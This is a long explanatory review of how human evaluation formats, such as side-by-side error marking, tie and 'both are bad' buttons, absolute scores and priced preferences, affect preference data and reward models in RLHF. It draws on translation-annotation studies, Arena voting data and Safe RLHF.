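Song and colleagues measured how consistently translators marked errors. They used a program to align the words of two translations and find marked errors in wording the two shared, then counted how often a translator had marked the error in both. In their example, if both translations contain the word "arabica", a translator who marks it as an error in one should also mark it in the other.

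| Result | Single marking | Side-by-side marking | Side-by-side ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency, Chinese–English | 26.8% | 67.5% | – |
| Consistency, English–German | 45.1% | 78.7% | – |
| Agreement between translators, Chinese–English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Agreement between translators, English–German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ties, Chinese–English | 7.4% | 16.6% | 18.6% |
| Ties, English–German | 6.9% | 11.5% | 16.2% |

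The agreement figures are Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. They measure how much translators agreed on which translation was better, and all six are low.

The single-marking column shows that absolute judgments don't automatically record shared errors. For Chinese–English, about three quarters of the marks on shared wording had no match in the other translation, although in principle a translator who reads each translation alone will mark the same mistake in both. When someone marks a shared error in A but overlooks it in B, only A loses points for it. Song and colleagues think this is why single marking produced so few ties.

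The translators also became more consistent about pairs of translations they had not seen together, with consistency rising from 26.8% to 46.9% for Chinese–English and from 45.6% to 63.5% for English–German. Song and colleagues suggest that practice with two translations at once sharpened the translators' standards.

### Does higher consistency mean more errors found?

Marking errors consistently doesn't necessarily mean being good at finding them. Suppose two translations share ten errors. One translator notices only two of them and marks both in each translation, which is perfectly consistent but misses the other eight. Another translator finds eight errors in each translation, marking six of the ten in both and the other four in only one. The second translator is less consistent but much better at finding errors.

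Side-by-side display also makes it easy to copy a mark from one translation to the other. A translator who finds an error on the left can look for the same words on the right, which raises consistency even though the translator has discovered nothing new. This is still useful because the shared error now counts against both translations, but it can't help with errors the translator overlooked on both sides. The consistency measure also doesn't count errors that the two translations express in different words.

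The error counts don't show that translators generally catch more errors when they see two translations side by side. For Chinese–English, the average translator marked 2,936 errors in single marking and 2,642 side by side. For English–German, the average rose from 900 to 946, possibly because one system's output appeared in two of the side-by-side pairs.

The evidence is better for major accuracy errors, meaning those that significantly change the meaning of the source. In Chinese–English, translators marked more of these errors when they saw two translations. Some of the increase came from relabeling certain terminology and style errors as accuracy errors. But when Song and colleagues reviewed 50 random segments from the system with the largest increase, they found many accuracy errors that the translators had marked side by side but had not marked at all when they saw only one translation.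 They suggest that the side-by-side display helps most when only one translation has the error, which fits Hsee's hypothesis. English–German showed no similar increase. The researchers also had no complete list of the real errors, so they could not calculate what share the translators found under either display.

Timing may also explain part of the increase, because the single marking was done in 2023, for another purpose, and the marking under both side-by-side protocols in 2024. Translators may have gained experience in between, or remembered some of the texts. The pairs that nobody saw together offer a rough check, because any change between the years should have affected them too. In the 2024 side-by-side marking, consistency was still 21 points higher for Chinese–English pairs shown on the same screen than for the other pairs, and 15 points higher for English–German. In the 2023 data,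 the two groups of pairs were within one point of each other. So roughly half of the increase seems to come from seeing the two translations together, and the rest could be practice, the passage of time or a lasting effect of working with pairs.

Song and colleagues also left out one Chinese–English translator who marked far more errors than the others, which reduced the main analysis from 377 segments to 220. The exclusion made little difference to the consistency results. With that translator included, consistency rose from 28.7% to 68.0%.

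Length could matter more for AI answers than for translations. In the shortest third of Chinese–English segments, averaging 13 words, translators agreed clearly more in side-by-side marking (0.32) than in single marking (0.22). In the longest third, averaging 53 words, they agreed slightly less in side-by-side marking (0.17 against 0.20). For English–German, they still agreed more in side-by-side marking in the longest third, but the gap was much smaller than in the shortest. Chatbot answers often run to several hundred words, and two of them may share almost no wording, so they are harder to line up by eye than two translations of the same sentence.

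### What the ranking left out

Side-by-side ranking showed both translations together, which seems to help, but recorded only how they ranked. On individual segments, how the translations were shown and what kind of judgment was recorded seem to have mattered about equally. Averaged over the two language pairs, side-by-side marking gave the same result (the same winner, or a tie in both) as side-by-side ranking for 63% of translation pairs, and as single marking for 64%. Single marking and side-by-side ranking, which differ in both respects, gave the same result for only 55%.

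Song and colleagues conclude that ranking is less sensitive than marking to small differences in quality. They point to two English–German systems whose translations the translators ranked as equal 37% of the time. Side-by-side marking produced ties for 29% of the same pairs, and single marking for 17%. Both kinds of marking put one system ahead by a margin too large to attribute easily to chance, while ranking put the other slightly ahead, a difference that could well be chance.

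In their Chinese–English results, by contrast, ranking showed a clear winner between one pair of systems, while neither kind of marking found a difference distinguishable from chance. The translators may have preferred one version for qualities such as rhythm, which error marking does not record, much as span-level feedback did not record Answer A's better organisation. Ranking thus seems to miss some differences in errors but capture other differences that marking leaves out.

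GPT-4's German translations scored about the same whether translators marked their errors alone or beside another translation. On a scale where lower is better, they scored −0.27 alone, −0.29 beside a strong competing system's translations, and −0.31 beside human reference translations. If the translators had judged each translation relative to the one beside it, GPT-4's would have scored worse next to good ones. This result covers only one system, but it suggests that marking specific errors protects a score from the cancellation that Houston and Sherman found, perhaps because the translators had to account for each fault instead of giving an overall impression.

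### Ratings of chatbot answers, alone and in pairs

For general questions to a chatbot, the evidence is older and weaker. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected judgments of short answers written by Alpaca-7B, a small early chatbot model. One group of crowd workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another group saw the answers in pairs and picked the better one or called them equal. The order implied by the first group's ratings disagreed with the second group's choices on 59% of 500 pairs.

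The ratings and the choices agreed on 41% of the pairs, only a little more than the 33% or so expected if the judgments were unrelated, given how often each method produced each outcome. The two methods favored opposite answers in only 14% of the pairs. In another 45%, one method gave a tie and the other a winner.

In a follow-up, Bansal and colleagues asked people to look at two answers together and rate each from 1 to 7, the same scale used for the single ratings (the bottom-left cell of the table). The orderings from the paired ratings disagreed with those from the single ratings in 58% of 500 comparisons. The researchers concluded that people attend to different qualities when they see two answers together.

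Bansal and colleagues may be right, but ordinary disagreement between raters could produce much of the 58%. About 80% of all ratings fell between 5 and 7, and one person's rating differed from the average of three others by 1.08 points, which is enough to break a tie or create one. To isolate the effect of the display, the researchers would have had to collect the single ratings twice and measure how often the two sets disagreed. Their explanation is also uncertain. They say that people reward dense answers when rating and accurate ones when comparing, but in one of their own examples, the people comparing preferred an answer for its density and the people rating marked it down for the same reason.

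The choice between rankings and ratings also affected the reward models trained on them. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on rankings and another on ratings, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. When people ranked the chosen answers against a reference answer, the rankings model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the ratings model raised it by 5.3. When people rated the answers instead, the gains were 4.3 and 5.0 points, respectively.

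*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) compares experts who judged aesthetic quality in pairs with experts who scored one item at a time. Among the experts who scored, individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Those who compared pairs agreed more closely with the group, although one never declared a tie and another did so 26% of the time. As in most such studies, the two formats differed both in how many items the experts saw at once and in the kind of verdict they gave, so the results don't separate the two effects. Aesthetic judgments also have no answer key, so the study couldn't measure how many errors each format missed.

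### Showing answers together and judging each one

*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) extends side-by-side marking to more than two texts. Annotators see several translations of the same document at once, mark the major and minor errors in each, and give each an absolute score from 0% to 100%. In a large trial with English–Japanese translations from 12 models, this took less time and produced less noisy judgments than the usual method of showing one translation at a time. Less noise does not prove that annotators found more errors, but it removes one reason for asking them only which text is better, because absolute scores can also be consistent when people see the texts together.

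The evidence favors showing raters both AI answers together, at least when the answers are short enough to compare closely, and recording a judgment of each. Seeing both gives raters a better chance of noticing an error in only one answer and of treating a shared error equally in both. Recording only a choice between "A" and "B" would discard much of what the comparison helped them notice.

Developers who also want a preference can ask for it on the same screen. Houston and Sherman's results suggest asking for it after the rater has marked or scored each answer, so that the choice can't lead the rater to discount the faults both answers share.

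## Tie and "both are bad" options

The easiest way to record more than a preference is to add buttons to the comparison. Arena offers "tie" and "both are bad" alongside the votes for A and B. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.8 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. Of these, 18.7% were ties and 17.0% were "both are bad", so more than a third had no winner.

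A both-bad button gives raters a way to report errors that both answers share. A rater who sees that both penicillin answers give the wrong year can object to both, but whether the objection ends up in the data depends on how raters use the button and what developers do with the votes.

### Four reasons for not picking a winner

| Why the rater picks no winner | Example | What the developers need |
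|---|---|---|
| The answers are equally good | Both give the right year and tell the story well | Nothing |
| The answers are equally bad | Both credit the discovery to the wrong person | A correct answer from outside the pair |
| The answers differ, but their merits balance | One is more accurate and the other much clearer | Separate ratings of accuracy and clarity |
| The rater cannot tell | They give different years, and the rater doesn't know which is right | A reference source or a more expert rater |

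If raters have only a tie button, they use it for all four cases. A both-bad button separates out the equally bad pairs, but only if raters reserve it for them. Raters on Arena may not, since *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes both buttons as being for users "who are unsure".

Some annotation guides combine different reasons for not choosing an answer into one option. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (Sun, Chow and colleagues, 2026), annotators compared models' answers to reasoning questions with the correct answer in view. Besides A, B and "tie", they could choose "both bad / cannot judge", which covered pairs where both answers were wrong or malformed and items that nobody could judge reliably. They chose it for 8.3% of 1,500 pairs. The label doesn't show whether the models or the question needs work. The researchers counted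 it as half a win for each side, like a tie, so two wrong answers had the same effect on the results as two right ones.

This did little harm to their own study, which only checked whether an automatic scorer ranked the models in the same order as people. "Cannot judge" was probably also rare, because people could see the correct answer. But anyone using those pairs as a list of the models' failures would have to check them again.

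The meaning of a single "equal" button seems to depend on the task. In *Explaining Human Preferences via Metrics for Structured 3D Reconstruction*, Langerman, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people, 11 of them professional 3D modellers, to compare computer-made wireframes of buildings with the correct wireframe in view. The raters tended to call all wireframes below a certain quality equal. Several explained that they would have to redo any totally wrong wireframe from scratch, so it didn't matter which one they got. Some raters did this less than others and kept trying to rank the bad wireframes. Average agreement between raters was about 80% on all pairs, but 90% on the pairs where they picked a winner.

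For chatbots, ties may more often mean "equally good". *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) finds that draws in Arena-style comparisons were 1.37 times as likely on very easy questions and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. Both models can easily be right on such questions. The paper concludes that a draw may reflect the question more than any equality between the models.

The share of ties also depends on the judge. On one set of arguments, people declared ties in 14% to 18% of comparisons, while the tie rates of LLM judges in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) ranged from low for larger models to 92% for one small model.

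### What a tie says about the scores

The Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability for A winning and one for B winning, and these sum to 1, so a tie has no probability. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes the two standard ways to add ties. Both can be written in terms of the gap between the scores, $d = r_A - r_B$.

Rao and Kupper's model, from 1967, assumes that raters cannot see a difference smaller than some threshold $\eta$ (eta):

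$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(d - \eta), \qquad P(B \text{ wins}) = \sigma(-d - \eta)$$

The remaining probability goes to a tie. If $\eta$ is 0, ties never happen and the formula is Bradley-Terry again.

Davidson's model, from 1970, gives ties a weight of their own, $\nu$ (nu):

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{d/2}}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu}{e^{d/2} + e^{-d/2} + \nu}$$

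For the penicillin answers, with their gap of 0.8, Rao and Kupper's model with $\eta$ = 0.6 predicts that A wins 55% of the time and B 20%, with 25% ties. Davidson's model with $\nu$ = 0.72 predicts 52%, 23% and 25%. The shared wrong date leaves the gap at 0.8, so it changes none of these percentages.

In both models, ties are most common when the two scores are equal and become rarer as the gap grows. Answer A and Answer C, the copy with the corrected date, are three points apart, which reduces ties to 6% in Rao and Kupper's model and 13% in Davidson's. Training a reward model on a tie therefore moves the two scores towards each other, whether both answers are excellent or both are wrong throughout.

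Real ties are also less regular than either formula predicts. When Ameli and colleagues fitted the two models to Arena's votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%. Letting the tie parameter vary between pairs of chatbots made the errors about a hundred times smaller. How often two chatbots tie therefore depends on more than the gap between them. But the extra parameters describe only how often a pair ties, and two chatbots could tie unusually often either because both succeed on easy questions or because both fail on hard ones.

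### Reward models trained without ties

Most preference data for RLHF come from raters who had to pick a winner. Liu and colleagues worked out what this does to a reward model if raters really behave as Rao and Kupper assume, and pick at random whenever they would have called a tie. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model fitted to those picks learns a gap $\hat{d}$ that satisfies

$$\sigma(\hat{d}) = P(A \text{ wins}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(\text{tie})$$

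The learned gap has the right sign but is always too small. With $\eta$ = 0.6, the penicillin gap of 0.8 shrinks to 0.74, which hardly matters. If raters need a much bigger difference before they notice it, say $\eta$ = 2, the same gap shrinks to 0.35. However far apart the answers are, the gap shrinks by at most 0.17 points in the first case and 1.3 in the second.

The answers stay in the same order, but reinforcement learning also uses the size of the gaps between their scores, and small gaps shrink by the largest proportion. A minor error in only one answer, such as the wrong city in Answer B, produces a small gap, so training would discourage it less than it should.

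A rater who can't tell which of two answers is more accurate may regularly choose the longer one rather than picking at random. These forced choices then train the reward model to score longer answers higher. A tie option would keep this bias out of the data.

Liu and colleagues propose collecting ties and fitting Rao and Kupper's model to them. For existing data without ties, they subtract the expected shrinkage during training. In their tests, language models trained with ties did better than those trained without, but open-source LLMs had supplied the tie labels. Their main stated limitation is that they found few sets of human judgments that include ties. Their case for a tie button is sound in theory but only lightly tested. It concerns the distances between answers and would not help a reward model detect that both answers in a tied pair are wrong.

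### When a rater presses "both bad"

A both-bad vote can carry that information, because it depends on a standard outside the pair. Chen and colleagues model it with one condition:

$$\text{both bad if } \max(q_A, q_B) < r$$

$q_A$ and $q_B$ are the qualities of the two answers as the rater perceives them, and $r$ is the lowest quality the rater will accept. If at least one answer reaches $r$, the rater picks the better one. Lowering both qualities by three points doesn't change the difference between them, but it may take the higher one below $r$.

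Whether a rater who notices an error presses "both bad" depends on how good the better answer is otherwise. In the earlier table of formats, an ideal rater who noticed everything scored Answer A at 4 out of 7 and Answer B at 3. A rater who accepts any answer scoring 3.5 or higher will vote for A, despite knowing that Fleming did not discover penicillin in 1938. Someone who believes the date would cast the same vote. Only a rater who requires a score above 4 will press "both bad".

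So a shared error changes the vote from "A" to "both bad" only when it lowers the better answer from acceptable to unacceptable. Suppose that, without the error, the better answers in a large set of pairs are spread evenly from 1 to 7, and the rater's standard is 3.5. An error that lowers each answer's score by half a point pushes the better answer below the standard in 8% of the pairs, and an error that lowers it by three points does so in 50%.

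A subtle error can be serious. The wrong dose of a drug can be hard to spot in a fluent answer, and a rater who spots it may reject both answers. The "both are bad" button is useful for errors like this. It is much less useful for a slip that the rater notices but forgives, and useless for one the rater misses, because $q$ stands for perceived quality, which an overlooked error doesn't lower.

The audit by Sun, Chow and colleagues offers weak evidence that good parts can keep annotators from rejecting answers with bad parts. When annotators compared two single answers, they chose "both bad / cannot judge" for 11% to 14% of pairs. When they compared two models' answers to several versions of a question as a bundle, they never chose it in 500 comparisons. This isn't a clean test, because the bundles came with a different instruction, to pick the more reliable model. But the same effect could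 occur with a chatbot answer of several hundred words, which is also a bundle of claims, since one false claim among thirty rarely makes the whole answer unacceptable.

The option to reject both answers also makes a win more informative than in a plain comparison. If the rater could have rejected both but voted for A, then A met that rater's standard. This gives developers who want good answers to imitate some filtering without extra work, though Answer A would pass despite its wrong date. B could still be nearly as good as A or far below the standard.

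### A standard that rises over time

The standard $r$ is in the rater's head, so it can change. To find out whether it does, Chen and colleagues compared Arena votes on the same pair of models at different dates. They used the 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models that had stayed the same, either because the vendor had published them as fixed, dated versions or because their weights were public.

The share of both-bad votes on a given pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month, and the mean share was 17.1%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

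The choices between answers were much steadier. Over the seven months of 2024 votes, which make up 92% of the total, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes had a trend of 0.00 points a month. The uncertainty allows for a change of up to 1.9 points in either direction over that period, while the both-bad share rose by about 14 points. The stronger model's share fell in 2023, but that year's votes are few and involve a small set of early models.

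The extra both-bad votes replaced decisive votes, and the share of ties barely changed. A rising standard should also turn some ties into both-bad votes. Perhaps few ties changed because, as the study of draws suggests, many occur on easy questions where both answers easily meet the standard.

Harder questions could also have produced the rise, but adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts left a trend of 1.63 points a month, and on easy English prompts it was still 1.30. The rise also appeared when the researchers followed the same voter over time (1.90 points a month). People who first visited later were harsher from their first recorded vote, by 1.25 points for each month later. Having just seen a strong model made no difference, which suggests that voters' standards change slowly with experience.

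The share of "both are bad" votes on Arena would have been a very misleading measure of the error rate. It was 19.4% of all votes in May 2023 and 20.6% in August 2024, even though a typical model from the later date would be expected to score about 78% against a typical one from the earlier date, where 50% means equally strong.

There is a remedy, which requires keeping some unchanged models in the mix. To correct the figures for one model, Chen and colleagues did the following:

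1. They took all the pairs of unchanged models that did not include it.
2. From these pairs they estimated how much the both-bad share had risen by each month.
3. They subtracted that rise from the figures for the model's own pairs and measured the trend that was left.

If the share on a model's pairs rose from 15% to 24% while the share on everyone else's rose by 8 points, only one point would be attributable to the model itself. The researchers applied this correction to 18 models. The average trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, and the number of models that appeared to be getting significantly worse fell from 17 to three.

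This is good evidence that the drift is common to all the models, and it makes rates from different months comparable. But it can't correct individual labels, because nobody can tell which both-bad votes from August 2024 would have been votes for A a year earlier. A training set that pools labels from both years therefore still mixes two standards. Showing raters the same saved answers at intervals would give a more reliable baseline than unchanged models do, because the questions would stay fixed too.

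The study identifies voters by network address, so "the same voter" may be several people in a household or office. The records contain no prompts or answers, so the checks on difficulty rely on an LLM's labels for the prompts. For prompts that recurred often, the estimate was similar (1.61) but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The data end in August 2024, and standards may have changed at a different pace since then.

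Most importantly for catching errors, the votes can't show whether visitors demanded more or read more closely. If visitors had learned to spot invented facts, some of the extra "both are bad" votes would reflect real errors that earlier visitors missed, but if they had only become harder to please, the extra votes would add no information about accuracy. Chen and colleagues suggest using answers with known flaws to tell the two explanations apart.

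### Dropping these votes or counting half a win

What a rater meant by "tie" or "both bad" is usually lost when votes are turned into rankings. Leaderboards built on the Bradley-Terry formula need wins and losses, so their makers either drop the other votes or count each one as half a win for both models. Ameli and colleagues describe the half-win rule as the earlier approach to Arena's ties. Chen and colleagues apply it to both ties and both-bad votes when they calculate each model's strength. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, drops ties because they don't favor either model, and calls the result a best case for telling two models apart. Methods that included ties made the differences between models look smaller.

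Suppose 100 people compare models X and Y, with 40 votes for X, 20 for Y and 40 for "both bad". If the leaderboard drops the both-bad votes, X wins 67% of the remaining votes. If it counts each as half a win for both models, X scores 60%. Both figures would be the same if the 40 both-bad votes had instead been ties between excellent answers.

Leaving out tie and "both are bad" votes has almost no effect on how models rank. When Chen and colleagues recalculated their ratings from decisive votes alone, the new ratings had a correlation of 0.999 with the old ones. But the new ratings don't show that visitors found neither answer acceptable in 40 of the 100 comparisons. A leaderboard could print the share of "both are bad" votes next to the rank, ideally with the correction for drift.

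The loss is more serious in training data. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), for example, leaves out ties when it prepares human judgments for training reward models. If developers treat both-bad votes the same way, they remove the prompts for which the model most needs a correct answer from another source and keep the ones it already handles acceptably. Counting a both-bad vote as half a win for each answer is no better for training, because the reward model learns only that the two answers are equal, as it would from a tie, and not that both are poor.

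Developers can therefore get more from both-bad votes by using them to list prompts that need an expert's answer than by including them in the preference formula. That works only if the label is separate from "tie" and "cannot judge". A both-bad vote also doesn't record which answer is better. Chen and colleagues recommend asking, for every pair, both which answer is better and whether the answers are acceptable. Labeling each answer pass or fail would record acceptability separately for A and B.

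The extra question takes time. Langerman and colleagues first asked their raters to sort three wireframes and mark whether the best one was acceptable. This took much longer than comparing pairs, and the order of the two worse wireframes was unreliable, so the team went back to simple pairs. Sorting three items instead of two probably caused much of the delay, so it is unclear how much time the acceptability question would add by itself.

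## Absolute scores and pass-or-fail labels

Two answers that share a mistake can both get low absolute scores. If an expert deducts three points from each penicillin answer for the wrong year, Answer A gets 4 instead of 7, and Answer B gets 3 instead of 6. The gap between them is still one point, but a reward model can learn from the lower scores.

Developers usually do this with regression. They train the reward model to predict each score, and the penalty is the squared difference between the prediction and the rater's score. A reward model that ignored the date and predicted 7 and 6 would incur a penalty of 3² + 3² = 18, and training would lower both predictions. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the penalty for the same predictions is 0.31 whether the date is right or wrong.

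A regression model's score also has meaning on its own. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) trained both regression and Bradley-Terry reward models. The regression models' scores typically stayed within the raters' range of 0 to 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley-Terry model's scores had no fixed meaning and ran from −33.5 to 2.7 on one benchmark, so the researchers recommend regression when developers need a cut-off for filtering example answers.

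### What a single score hides

Raters use scales differently, and one rater's standard can drift, as it did on Arena. A common remedy is to subtract each rater's average score and divide by the spread of that rater's scores. But if a rater's average is low because they received a batch of bad answers, subtracting it removes some of the information that absolute scores were meant to add.

Scales are also coarse. For Nvidia's data, annotators saw a prompt with two answers, scored each answer on a five-point scale for helpfulness and four other qualities, and then said which was better and by how much. The difference in helpfulness scores correlated strongly (0.90) with the strength of the preference. But when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

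Suppose a rater judges an answer to a fraction of a point, then rounds to the nearest whole point. A fault worth a quarter of a point changes the score only about one time in four, while a two-point fault always changes it. Averaging over many answers reveals small faults, but most individual scores don't reflect them. A pass-or-fail label is even coarser, since a fault affects it only by moving the answer from pass to fail. A direct comparison of two answers can be better at catching a small error that only one of them contains.

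A single number also comes without a reason, so the reward model needs many other examples to learn whether a 4 reflects a false date or a muddled structure.

### Training on ratings or comparisons

Nvidia's annotators gave both kinds of judgment on the same answers, so Wang and colleagues could compare the two formats. They started every reward model from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model and tested each one on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the better of two answers a higher score.

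| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings of all five qualities | 92.4 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighting multiplies the Bradley-Terry penalty by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Combining comparisons with ratings worked best, and further adjusting that model's weights raised its score to 94.1, the highest of more than 140 reward models in October 2024. The researchers concluded that the choice of format hardly matters as long as training uses everything the annotators recorded. Discarding the strength of preference hurt performance more than choosing comparisons over ratings did.

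However, RewardBench was poorly suited to showing the main advantage of absolute scores, which is that they can mark both answers as bad. It measures only whether the better answer gets the higher score, so a reward model would get no credit for giving two bad answers low scores. The researchers had also removed the clearest cases of this kind from the comparison data by excluding judgments in which annotators declared that neither answer was valid.

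In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, also from Nvidia, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) called RewardBench "no longer relevant" for the best reward models, which were scoring above 95%. The right and wrong answers in its mathematics tasks also had different formatting, which could give them away. The team preferred RM-Bench, whose chat questions pair a correct answer with a copy containing a planted error, sometimes a single changed word. The model that had scored 94.1 on RewardBench scored 70.7% on RM-Bench. It scored 48.0%, below the 50% expected from guessing, on the hard part, where the wrong answer is longer or more elaborately formatted.

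Better comparisons raised the score. A newer Llama model scored 64.5% on the hard part when the team trained it on the 2024 comparisons, and 80.0% when they trained it on new comparisons in languages other than English. The low score of 48.0% therefore doesn't prove that comparisons can't train a reward model to detect small errors. The new data contain no ratings, so these results don't show whether ratings would have worked even better.

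### Agreement on every answer, disagreement about the model

A comparison also records only ordinal data, meaning which answer is better but not by how much. The size of the difference matters when training improves some answers at the expense of others. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no training method using only ordinal data can pick the most preferred available model for every possible set of preferences.

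The proof needs only two prompts and two models. Suppose one prompt asks for the dose of a drug and the other for a history of penicillin. Model 1 gives the right dose and a clumsy history. Model 2 gives a wrong dose and a polished history, and the two models are otherwise identical. A nurse and a magazine editor judge them, with these invented values for each improvement:

| Judge | Right dose instead of wrong | Polished history instead of clumsy | Preferred model |
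|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 10 | 1 | Model 1, by 9 |
| Editor, who never asks about doses | 1 | 2 | Model 2, by 1 |

The nurse and the editor both prefer the right dose and the polished history, so they produce identical comparison data. A training method given this data and the same two models must make the same choice for both judges, which will be wrong for one of them. More comparisons don't help, because the judges would agree on those too.

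The theorem therefore shows that wins and losses alone can't determine whether a trivial gain on one prompt justifies a serious error on another. Such trades happen in training. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out examples during a run of direct preference optimization, and 27% ended with a higher penalty than they started with, although the average penalty fell.

But the theorem is about a guarantee for all possible preferences, and a method without that guarantee can still usually choose well. The theorem also assumes that people always pick the answer they prefer. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people choose partly at random, and the share who pick A indicates how much better A is. Whitfill and Slocum reply that almost everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake or one without dangerous medical advice, so the shares would be nearly equal in the two cases,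 though removing the dangerous advice is worth far more. Most training data also contain only one comparison per pair, so there is no share to measure.

Disagreement between raters causes a related problem on a single prompt. Suppose a quarter of raters notice that Answer B gives a dangerous dose and value A five points higher. The rest miss the error and value B 0.68 points higher for its style. If each rater chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, the votes split 50–50, as they would if every rater were indifferent. Yet raters value A 0.74 points higher on average. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey that applies voting theory to AI training, explain that this can happen whenever the formula linking preference strength to votes isn't a straight line. The votes of many raters with a mild preference can therefore offset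 those of a few who see a serious error.

The survey also describes smaller additions to pairwise comparisons than a full score. Under certain assumptions, asking each rater for two comparisons, or for the best of three answers, can reveal much more about the mix of opinions. The time a rater takes to choose can also indicate how strong the preference is.

### Asking people to price an improvement

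Whitfill and Slocum borrowed their method from economics. They showed people two answers and asked how much they would pay to replace the worse one with the better. Five labelers priced more than 25,000 pairs from Arena and an Anthropic dataset. They didn't actually pay, and they reported that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than just choosing the better answer. The researchers divided each labeler's prices by the spread of those prices, so that a labeler who named high prices wouldn't dominate the results.

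Training then fits the gap between two scores to the price $w$, with the penalty

$$(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}} - w)^2$$

If people would pay ten dollars for the right dose and one dollar for the polished history, the reward model learns that the first improvement is worth ten times as much as the second. Whitfill and Slocum argue that ordinary rating scales don't support such ratios, because an answer rated 1 out of 5 isn't meaningfully one-fifth as good as one rated 5.

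In the best test, people judged whole models, which was feasible because the two models in each pair differed on only three prompts. Training on prices favored a model the person liked at least as much as the other in 90% of 401 cases, compared with 83% for training on plain choices. The two methods disagreed in only 48 cases, where training on prices was right 92% of the time and training on choices 33%. This supports the theorem's practical point, although choices alone were usually enough.

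In ordinary training, the gain was smaller and more mixed. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on each kind of data and tested the results on held-out pairs. Both models favored the answer people preferred about half the time (51.6% for the one trained on prices, 51.1% for the one trained on choices). Weighting each pair by its price raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%. On pairs where Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the difference to be one of substance, the price-trained model scored 47.2% and the choice-trained model 44.8%. Where the difference was one of style, they scored 55.6% and 66.7%. Training on prices therefore seems to shift a model towards differences that matter more, but the accuracy of both models was too low to show that either had become good at detecting errors.

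The prices still don't reflect an error that both answers share, because they depend only on the difference between the answers. Whitfill and Slocum prove that, with enough priced pairs, their method would nevertheless find the most preferred model, since lowering the value of every answer to a prompt by the same amount doesn't change which model is most preferred. Their theorem therefore supports recording how much better one answer is than the other, which doesn't require recording how good either one is.

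### A fixed boundary between safe and unsafe

Pass-or-fail labels do record a level, and developers can use them alongside comparisons. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) did this for harmful answers. Crowd workers first labeled each answer safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, and unsafe otherwise. They then ranked two answers to the same prompt by harmlessness and, separately, by helpfulness.

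The helpfulness rankings trained an ordinary reward model. The judgments of harm trained a second one, the cost model, which gives each answer a cost $c$ that should be higher for more harmful answers. For a pair in which raters judged the first answer more harmful, its penalty is

$$-\log\sigma(c_1 - c_2) - \log\sigma(s_1 c_1) - \log\sigma(s_2 c_2)$$

The first term is the Bradley-Terry penalty for the comparison. In the other two, $s$ is +1 for an answer labeled unsafe and −1 for one labeled safe. The penalty on an unsafe answer therefore shrinks as its cost rises further above zero, and the penalty on a safe answer shrinks as its cost falls further below zero.

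Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary answer that has a cost of zero and lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe. An unsafe answer is more harmful than this one, and a safe answer is less harmful. Nobody has to write the imaginary answer, but every cost is measured relative to it.

Suppose raters label both answers in a pair unsafe and judge the first worse. The table compares a cost model that wrongly scores both as safe with another that scores each answer three points higher.

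| Costs given to the two answers | Comparison term | Label terms | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and −2 (both on the safe side) | 0.31 | 1.31 + 2.13 | 3.75 |
| 2 and 1 (both on the unsafe side) | 0.31 | 0.13 + 0.31 | 0.75 |

The comparison term is the same in both rows, so it alone gives no reason to correct the first model. The labels add three points to that model's total penalty, and training raises both costs.

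Developers can also use the boundary when training the language model. Dai and colleagues maximize helpfulness while keeping the average cost below a limit. A multiplier sets how heavily cost counts against helpfulness, and it rises while the average is above the limit. If every answer to a prompt has the same high cost, that cost gives no reason to prefer one answer over another, but it raises the average and so increases the pressure towards safety on other prompts, where some answers are safe. Adding three points to every cost would therefore change this kind of training, whereas ordinary RLHF would cancel out such a shift.

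### The trouble with ranking two safe answers

The comparison term still applies when both answers are harmless. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) object that the term forces the cost model to give the slightly less safe answer a higher cost, which may push that answer over the boundary between safe and unsafe.

They illustrate this with a very safe answer whose cost is fixed at −0.9 and a second safe answer that raters always judge slightly more harmful. Five answers to a prompt form ten pairs but have only five labels. If the comparisons count twice as much as the labels, the second answer's cost settles at about +0.1, which is on the unsafe side even though the answer is labeled safe.

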